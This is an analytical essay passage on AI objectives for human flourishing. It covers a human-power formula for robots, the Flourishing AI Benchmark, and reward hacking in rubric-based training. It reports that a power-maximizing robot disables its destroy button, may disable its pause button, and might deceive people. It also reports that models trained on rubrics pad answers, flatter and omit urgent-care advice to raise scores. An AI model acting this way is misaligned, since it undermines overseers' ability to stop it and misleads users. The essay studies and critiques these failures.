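With ξ at 1, no gain to one other person can make up for her loss, but gains to two others can if each rises above four goals. With ξ at 2, gains to three others can't make up for it, however large, but gains to four others can if each rises above four goals.

This handles the earlier choice between two plans for a user and a bystander. The first plan let the user reach 32 states and the bystander 1, and the second let them reach 8 and 2. If each state counts as a goal and ξ is 1, the total penalties are 1.03 and 0.63, so the AI would choose the second plan, which lets the bystander reach more states.

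Protecting one person against a million others requires a ξ of about 20. A small gain then counts about a million times as much for someone with 1 bit of power as for someone with 2, which brings the formula close to leximin and its extreme concern for the worst off. The protection also covers only a complete loss. With ξ at 1, if the robot leaves the protected person one certain goal and a one-in-four chance of the other, raising just one other person from 2 goals to 18 is enough to make up for it.

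A further problem is that the formula combines people at each moment before it combines moments. Suppose two people alternate between 2 bits and 0 bits, so that one always has 2 while the other has 0. The score is the same as if one person had 2 bits all her life and the other never had any. This difference matters greatly to a theory that treats each person as an end. The researchers describe an alternative that combines each person's lifetime first, which would distinguish the two cases. They give mainly pragmatic reasons for not adopting it, including that their formula is easier to compute and follows the practice of climate economists.

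Every person with finite power adds a penalty, so the score also falls when the population grows. When ξ is 1, one person with 1 bit of power gives a total of 1 bit, and two such people give 0. The model avoids this problem by keeping the set of people fixed, but a system that could influence births would score higher by preventing them. The researchers expect very large applications to raise problems of population ethics similar to those in theories of welfare.

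### What such a robot would do

The paper's predictions come from toy models with a handful of states, usually with one person. Four of them have proofs.

The first concerns how many options to offer. The model assumes a person who chooses better options more often but makes mistakes, with βₕ measuring how reliably she chooses. The robot then offers about

(*e*^βₕ − 1)/(ζ − 1)

options. If βₕ is 3, she picks the option she wants 95 per cent of the time from a menu of two. With ζ at 2, the robot would give her a menu of 19, from which she would get the wrong one 47 per cent of the time. The researchers present the limit as a way to avoid overwhelming people, and it does stop the menu from growing forever. Still, a person who ends up with the wrong thing nearly half the time might well feel overwhelmed. For her to get what she wants about 90 per cent of the time, the menu would have to shrink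 to three options, which takes a ζ of about 7.

The robot also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order a tenth of the time and γₕ is 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, the attainability of what she wants is 0.89. Asking her to confirm once raises this to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay. This calculation assumes the robot considers only her present power. A more patient robot would ask more often, since she keeps her options while it waits.

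The robot makes binding commitments because people plan better when they know how a machine will respond. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) illustrates this with a robot that can do task A or task B for a person. If the robot labels a button for each task and she always presses the right one, she has 1 bit of power. If the buttons are unlabelled, she has only an even chance of getting the task she wants, which gives −1 bit when ζ is 2. Doing one of the tasks without asking her gives 0 bits, so by this measure it is better than offering unlabelled buttons.

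The fourth result is the most worrying. The robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In most cases it disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help for good. Whether it accepts a pause depends on how useful it estimates it is. If the person has 100 bits with its help and 90 without, the robot leaves the pause button working only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven. The limit is approximately 1 divided by the number of bits the robot estimates it adds, so at 50 bits it would leave the button working only if the chance of a pause was below about 2 per cent. People have most reason to pause a robot when its judgment is wrong, but a robot that overestimates its own help would disable the button.

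Other predictions are unproven. The robot would probably follow social norms that help people reach their goals, and share resources equally unless power grows very steeply with resources. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can use.

A robot that maximizes total human power might deceive people about one another. Suppose two farmers share a well, and each would take less water if she believed the other was doing so. The robot could tell each farmer that the other was already taking less before this was true. The researchers aren't sure such effects are undesirable, because the effects occur only when they raise total human power. But planning one's own life is a central capability on Nussbaum's list, and people who plan on false beliefs have less of it. The researchers do suggest penalizing the robot for leaving people with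 beliefs that differ from its own model.

The 2025 paper also includes a small learning experiment. A robot shared a grid with one person, who was behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any information about where she wanted to go. Because the experiment included only one person, it couldn't test the formula for sharing power.

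### Eight trivial goals and four vital ones

Suppose the robot can secure one of two sets of goals for a woman. The first has four goals: voting, seeing a doctor, learning to read and travelling safely. The second has eight, each to paint her front door a different colour. The robot chooses the door colours because they give her 3 bits, while the first set gives her 2. This result follows from neutrality, the axiom that only the attainabilities matter, and doesn't depend on reliability or on inequality between people.

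Economists found a simpler version of this problem decades ago. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (first published in 1990), Pattanaik and Xu (2016) showed that under three plausible axioms, the only way to rank menus by freedom is to count their options. Foster (2010) explains the axioms in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*. The first is that adding the same option to two menus never changes which offers more freedom. The second is that two options offer more freedom than one, and the third is that all menus with a single option offer equal freedom. Foster weakened the first two and found that the third still allowed little except counting, perhaps up to some ceiling. The result therefore comes from the third axiom, which treats options as interchangeable. Foster thinks this makes sense only when we know nothing about the options' quality, which is rarely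 true.

Foster also conjectured that similar axioms for partly available options would lead to a sum that weights each option by its availability. The formula for individual power has nearly this form, so it has the same weakness as counting options.

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, raises a similar objection to Sen's description of freedom as a general good. She argues that some freedoms are trivial, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, and others are bad, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race. Sen replied that freedom is good in itself but that people can use it badly. Nussbaum answers that some freedoms are unjust by definition.

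An AI maximising Heitzig and Potham's formula would often oppose the employer, since discrimination takes power from people who usually have less of it. But it would still weigh the employer's gain against the loss to the people turned away, so it could favour letting the employer discriminate if those people had enough other options. Nussbaum wouldn't count the employer's freedom to discriminate as a gain at all.

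### Rewarding what is already within reach

A threshold directs help to whatever a person lacks most. The reliability axiom does the opposite. Suppose a girl has a 0.8 chance of finishing school and a 0.4 chance of getting medical treatment when she needs it, and the robot can move a tenth from one to the other. With ζ at 2:

| | School | Treatment | Effective number of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
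| Move a tenth to treatment | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Move a tenth to school | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.90 |

The robot would improve her schooling at the expense of her treatment, which was already less secure. A ζ below 1 would reverse this, but it would also make four goals with a 50% chance each worth more than two certain ones. Because ζ controls both how much reliability matters and which goals come first, no value of it both favours reliable goals and prioritises the goal that is furthest behind.

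The protection for a person's last bit doesn't help here either, because it applies between people. Within one life, the terms add up, so the robot can let a person's chance of voting fall to zero if it makes two other goals certain. Nussbaum writes that a society that neglects one central capability to promote the others has "shortchanged its citizens". By that standard, the robot could shortchange everyone even if it treated them equally.

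### Why the researchers avoid a list

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives two reasons for not using a list like the one in London and Heidari's model. A list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile, and the AI would have to understand what the items mean to apply it. The researchers think a robot can more reliably work out which states of the world a person can reach than whether she has enough affiliation or practical reason. They also avoid learning each person's actual goals, because goals change and behaviour doesn't fully reveal them.

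These are fair engineering reasons, but the robot still needs a set of possible goals, and someone has to decide how finely to divide them. Splitting one goal that is certain to be achieved into eight such goals adds seven to the sum. The researchers acknowledge this distortion and suggest making every state in the robot's model a goal. The level of detail in the model then determines the weights, as it does with empowerment. They also warn that a convenient choice of goals or model could lead to wishful thinking.

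Sen avoids a fixed list of capabilities so that the people affected can decide what matters. The neutrality axiom gives every goal the same weight in advance, so those people have nothing left to decide.

Designers still have to choose seven parameters:

| Parameter | Effect of a larger value | Value in the 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| γₕ | Goals that take longer to attain count for more | 0.99 |
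| ζ | Reliable goals count for more | 2 |
| ξ | The least powerful people get more protection | 1 |
| γᵣ | Later power counts for more | 0.99 |
| η | Power stays more even over time | 1.1 |
| ρ | Uncertainty costs more | 1 (implied by the formula) |
| β | The robot chooses the higher-scoring action more often | 5 |

The axioms limit most of these parameters to a range, but choosing within that range is a value judgment, and few people could say whether a particular setting is right. With ξ at 1, for example, taking one option from someone who has 100 is acceptable if another person with 100 gains two, or if a person with 200 gains five.

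### Weights, groups and limits

The simplest fix is to give goals different weights, which Foster suggests for counts of options. If each vital goal in the example counted three times as much as a door colour, the four vital goals would outweigh the colours by 12 to 8. But thirteen colours would outweigh them again, because a weighted sum still lets enough trivial goals make up for the loss of a vital one.

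The objective also needs a way to set its weights. The researchers suggest that the robot could learn which goals a person is likely to have and weight them accordingly. But a robot that learned from a woman who had stopped hoping to go to school would give schooling little weight. Prices wouldn't be a good source of weights either. Nussbaum points out that motorcyclists might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. And a robot that knew nothing about people's goals would gain little from weighting them by likelihood, since treating all possible preferences as equally likely can, as Foster notes, lead back to counting.

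Grouping the goals would do more. A designer could sort them by Nussbaum's ten capabilities, find *X* within each group, and then combine the groups with the formula that the proposal uses for people. The eight door colours would then raise *X* in only one group. The result about the last bit would also apply within a single life. If a woman had two effective goals in each group, no gains in the other nine could make up for falling to one goal in politics if ξ was at least 3.32, since 2^3.32 is about 10. Each group would need at least one goal that is always attained, because a group with no effective goals would make the penalty infinite.

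This repair gives up neutrality and requires the list that the researchers wanted to avoid. Someone must also decide which group each goal belongs to, and splitting a goal within a group would still raise the score. But a bad split would do limited damage, because a higher count in one group can remove only that group's own penalty.

Another option in the paper is to use power as a limit instead of a target. The robot would help its user with whatever she asks, as long as it doesn't expect total human power to fall in the long run. It would have much less reason to pursue trivial options, since it would gain nothing by raising power above the limit. But a limit on the total still lets one person's gains offset another's losses, except where the formula protects someone's last bit of power. Separate limits for each person and each group of goals would be closer to Nussbaum's minimum, but the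 robot might then have no action that satisfies all of them.

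## The Flourishing AI Benchmark and training language models on several values

Heitzig and Potham avoided listing important goals partly because a robot would have to understand them. Language models can at least discuss friendship, health and purpose fluently, so a designer could list what matters in a life and have one model grade another's answers against the list. The Flourishing AI Benchmark has done this since July 2025, rating models on seven dimensions of a good life and combining the results into one score.

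Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025). They work for Gloo, which directed the research, and for the company Valkyrie Intelligence. In *New Flourishing AI Benchmark Measures Performance of Top LLMs*, Gloo describes itself as a technology platform for "the faith ecosystem" that serves more than 100,000 faith, ministry and nonprofit leaders.

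### How faith became the seventh dimension

Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard, is the source of five of the dimensions: happiness, health, meaning, character and close relationships. He chose them because nearly everyone wants them and people seek them for their own sake. A longer version of his measure adds financial stability, which helps people keep the other five.

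VanderWeele regarded religious community, like family, work and education, as a pathway to flourishing rather than a component of it. Hilliard and colleagues made faith a dimension of its own, citing a finding by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, that people with an active connection to a church tend to do better in many areas of life. That finding would support calling religious community fertile in Wolff and de-Shalit's sense, but it doesn't make faith one of the ends. Their other argument, that communion with God is central to what flourishing means for many believers, is better. But this is a reason to include faith for believers, and the benchmark applies it to everyone. Nussbaum instead lists freedom of worship, which a person can have without practising any religion. The benchmark has no dimension for two of her other capabilities, play and taking part in politics.

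### From 1,229 questions to one score

About 69 per cent of the original 1,229 questions are multiple choice, according to the paper, and many come from existing exams in subjects like anatomy and philosophy. The rest require a written answer to a question such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?"

A second language model, acting as an expert in the relevant dimension, grades the written answers. Its rubric has 25 weighted yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer is actionable. The highest possible total is 32.5, and promoting harmful behaviour subtracts 100 points. Negative totals count as zero, and the rest are rescaled to a maximum of 100. Judges for the other dimensions also grade the answer if they classify it as relevant to theirs. For example, if advice about retirement savings suggests talking to one's family, the relationships judge scores it too.

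Each dimension's score therefore has three parts: accuracy on its multiple-choice questions, grades for answers to its own written questions, and grades for answers to other dimensions' questions. The dimension's score is the geometric mean of these parts, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores. Hilliard and colleagues set the pass mark at 90, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". None of the 28 models they tested reached it. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 72, and the average was 60.

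The most recent results are in Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), published in June:

| Dimension | o3, 2025 | Average of 28 models, 2025 | Average of 36 models, June 2026 | The 36 models on the Christian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 87 | 58 | 70 | 61 |
| Relationships | 79 | 67 | 84 | 75 |
| Happiness | 68 | 65 | 82 | 66 |
| Meaning | 66 | 56 | 74 | 59 |
| Health | 83 | 72 | 81 | 75 |
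| Finances | 88 | 81 | 84 | 72 |
| Faith | 43 | 35 | 80 | 50 |

The best overall scores in June were 83 to 84, still below the pass mark. Most of the rise since 2025 seems to come from changes to the test rather than improvements in the models. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) explains that Gloo cut the questions to 807 after an expert review and increased the share of written ones. Five models took both the original and revised tests in December 2025, and each scored 12 to 15 points higher on the revised one. For example, o3 rose from 72 to 84. The average over all models rose by 18 points, from 60 to 78. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025) nonetheless presents the higher scores as evidence that the models are steadily improving.

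The Christian version uses the same questions but has the judges play Christian experts. In December, the average score was 17 points lower on this version. Skytland and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user who is struggling to forgive a friend. An answer that recommended journaling, therapy and time did well with the general judges. The Christian judges preferred one that quoted Scripture and suggested prayer. So the score depends heavily on whose idea of a good life the judges apply, and users aren't asked for theirs in either version.

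### One low dimension

Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean to ensure that a model can't make up for a weakness in one dimension with strength in another. The effect is smaller than this suggests. The table keeps o3's other six scores from 2025 and changes only faith:

| Faith | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 79.1 | 78.7 |
| 43 (actual) | 73.4 | 71.6 |
| 20 | 70.1 | 64.2 |
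| 5 | 68.0 | 52.7 |
| 0 | 67.3 | 0 |

The geometric mean lowers o3's actual score by less than two points. The penalty becomes severe only when a dimension's score is near zero, as with life expectancy in the Human Development Index. A model that scored 100 in six dimensions could score 48 in the seventh and still reach 90 overall. Hilliard and colleagues sometimes apply the 90-point mark to each dimension separately, which would be a true threshold in Nussbaum's sense.

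### Good answers and better lives

The benchmark measures text. Someone with chronic foot pain may get excellent advice but be unable to afford a clinic, so her capability to move about doesn't change. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that a study would have to follow people over time to find out whether they flourish because of a model's advice. A study of capabilities would also have to determine what the advice enabled them to do, whether or not they did it.

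The score is questionable even as a measure of advice. Gloo reports that a detailed answer about treatments for foot pain got 21 out of 100, partly because it cited no sources. In the original character test, models had to say which of two short scenarios was clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. GPT-4o mini got 6 per cent right, while guessing among the four options would give 25. The question format probably explains this result more than the model's character does. Between December and June, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the character questions fell from 83 to 37 per cent.

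The judges are unstable too. Scores for several of GPT-OSS 120B's answers on faith rose from 0 in December to the 70s and 80s in June, although the model's weights are openly published and should not have changed. Gloo describes the new answers as warmer and more spiritual, but the faith judge had also begun to rate many more of the model's answers as relevant, and the company is unsure why. In 2025, Hilliard and colleagues had not yet compared their judges with human ones.

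### If the score became a reward

On its *Flourishing AI Initiative* web page, Gloo encourages "optimizing models toward comprehensive flourishing metrics". The company already tunes models on Christian content. These models score 72 to 85 for faith on the Christian version of the benchmark, while in December no model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI reached 60. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) also want flourishing to be a technical target for AI, but they warn against treating well-being as "a single objective to maximize" because people should be able to shape their own lives. Their team includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

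If developers used the benchmark as a reward, training would push a model with o3's 2025 scores hardest on faith, even for users with no interest in it, because an extra point for faith raises the total about twice as much as an extra point for finances. The model would also learn to avoid subjects it handles badly. The relationships judge grades an answer about money only if the answer touches on relationships, so a model that handles relationships badly can raise its average by leaving them out. An answer that only defers to someone else gets zero, the same as a harmful one. That rule may make sense in a test that doesn't try to measure whether a model knows when to defer, but it would be dangerous to teach to a model that people consult about their health.

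### How a rubric becomes a reward

Nobody seems to have published results from training on this benchmark, but developers train on similar rubrics in medicine, science and writing. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two methods. In explicit aggregation, a judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is

*R* = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria).

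In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole list with its weights and returns one overall score. In either case, the usual training algorithm samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

Suppose a parent writes that her baby has a fever. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining when to seek urgent care and 1 point each for eight easy items, such as mentioning fluids. An answer that explains when to seek care and covers two easy items scores 7/13, or 0.54. One that covers all eight easy items but omits urgent care scores 8/13, or 0.62, so training favours the second answer.

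*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this in practice. After training on medical rubrics, a 4-billion-parameter model covered more of the criteria in a standard medical test, and its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that doctors had written about getting the main decision right. It replied to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Length was not the cause, since cutting the answers by 42 per cent didn't help. Before any training, the researchers had edited the original model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice removed only 0.9.

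A language model, not a doctor, judged whether the answers met the doctors' criteria. The damage also depended on the subject. In writing and dialogue, judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model. But the medical result is the kind of compensation that Nussbaum rules out, and training produces it in the easiest way available.

The weights may not even have the effect the designer intended. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines judges that give each criterion a continuous score. If answers that name a warning sign score 30 points higher on that criterion than answers that don't, while tactful answers score 10 points higher for tact, equal weights make the warning sign count three times as much. UNDP's choice of bounds has a similar effect on the Human Development Index. Rescaling each criterion would make the gaps equal, but in one test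 it reduced the share of groups of answers that the judge ranked entirely correctly from 75 to 70 per cent, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the judge's random errors.

### Better judges and incomplete rubrics

A model can also exploit the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models against a weak judge and a strong one, then checked the results with three leading models. In medicine, the share of criteria newly credited by the weak judge that all three checkers rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The weak judge was GPT-4o mini, one of the two judges that Gloo uses.

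A stronger judge didn't solve the problem. When the checkers used the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8 per cent of medical prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics are partly responsible, because about 90 per cent of their weight is for including something and only about 9 per cent is for being correct or avoiding faults. This is plausible, since it is easier to list useful facts than all the ways to mislead someone, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

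Cruder exploits include flattery, self-praise and padding, which *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as typical of rubric-based training.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that criteria are easiest to exploit when they are the same at every step and for every prompt, because a trick that satisfies one works everywhere. Gloo's 25 general questions fit that description. The paper proposes leaving out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step. On science questions, this raised the score a stronger judge gave an 8-billion-parameter model late in training from 50.4 to as much as 57.4. The score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy.

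### Changing how the criteria combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested whether the problem lay in the criteria or in adding them up. The researchers kept the wording but grouped the criteria, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every item in it. This recovered a third of the loss on the doctors' criteria. Their full method also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer has a fault such as delaying urgent care. With this method, the trained model scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria instead of 26.0, and also covered more of the ordinary rubric. That is still below the untrained model's 54.1, and a good result in one group can make up for a failure in another.

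*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) goes further and puts essential criteria first. An answer gets zero if it fails one of them or only partly meets two, however many extras it includes. Like Nussbaum's minimum, this rule doesn't rank the failures. If every answer in a group gets zero, the model can't learn from that group which answer came closest.

Letting the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40 per cent of the loss, slightly more than grouping the unchanged criteria did. Scoring the list as a whole may therefore weigh the items better than a fixed formula does, at least in medicine.

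### Written values instead of a score

Developers can also describe in writing what a model should value and let it use judgment in each case. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI organizes its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness comes first in the sense that the model should serve what people value, within firm limits that OpenAI sets. The company dropped many detailed style rules because it thinks more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. Anthropic's constitution explains how its model Claude should act and why.

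Documents like these can give different values different roles. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose that an AI system should aim at competence, with accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints that it never sacrifices for that aim. They point out that a system scored on how people's lives turn out would learn to tell useful lies, since patients who are overconfident about a treatment are more likely to stick to it. Even a benchmark that measured real flourishing would have this fault. Kazeev and Phan accept, though, that how strictly the constraints are enforced has to depend partly on what users will tolerate, so their assistant would write a persuasive sales pitch but wouldn't invent a testimonial.

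Written values guide a model only if training makes it follow them in unforeseen situations. Kutasov and colleagues, in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), found that this can work. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test improved results on the test but not in separate audits.

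Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), also from Anthropic, is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training can carry over, because Lindsey is describing what often happens. Although Lindsey's remark comes from a note on research priorities rather than an experiment, it is the better guide to what a developer should expect by default.

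### Does judgment escape the weights?

A rubric with fixed weights sets the trade-off between goods before the user writes anything. A model that uses judgment can instead adjust the importance of each good to her circumstances, as Sen wanted. It can also ask her which matters more, or tell her that neither option is clearly better.

But training still shapes how the model judges. If a judge model gives each sample answer in a group one score for honesty and care together, those scores rank the answers, and the model being trained learns from thousands of such rankings. The rankings need not follow a single trade-off rate, since the judge can weigh the values differently each time, but the model ends up with a tendency to resolve conflicts in certain ways. Wang would add that it cannot then revise its objectives as Sartre's student could. Training on explanations and stories depends less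 on such scores, so it does less to reward easy ways of raising them. The balance between values then comes from the examples that developers chose to write.

Judgment is also harder to inspect than a formula. Ravallion could calculate the value that the Human Development Index implied for a year of life because UNDP had published the equation. Nobody can calculate from OpenAI's five values how much less honest its model would be to spare someone's feelings. Because one model advises millions of people, its habits of judgment work much like the liver committee's standing rule, except that no committee chose them.

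Researchers could reveal some of these habits by describing a conflict between two goods, gradually increasing the amount of one, and noting where the model changes its advice. They could then repeat the test with different wording and with different facts about the person. If the switching point moved when the person was hungry but not when the question was rephrased, the model would be responding to reasons that a fixed weight ignores. If it moved with the wording, the written values would have little effect on that choice.
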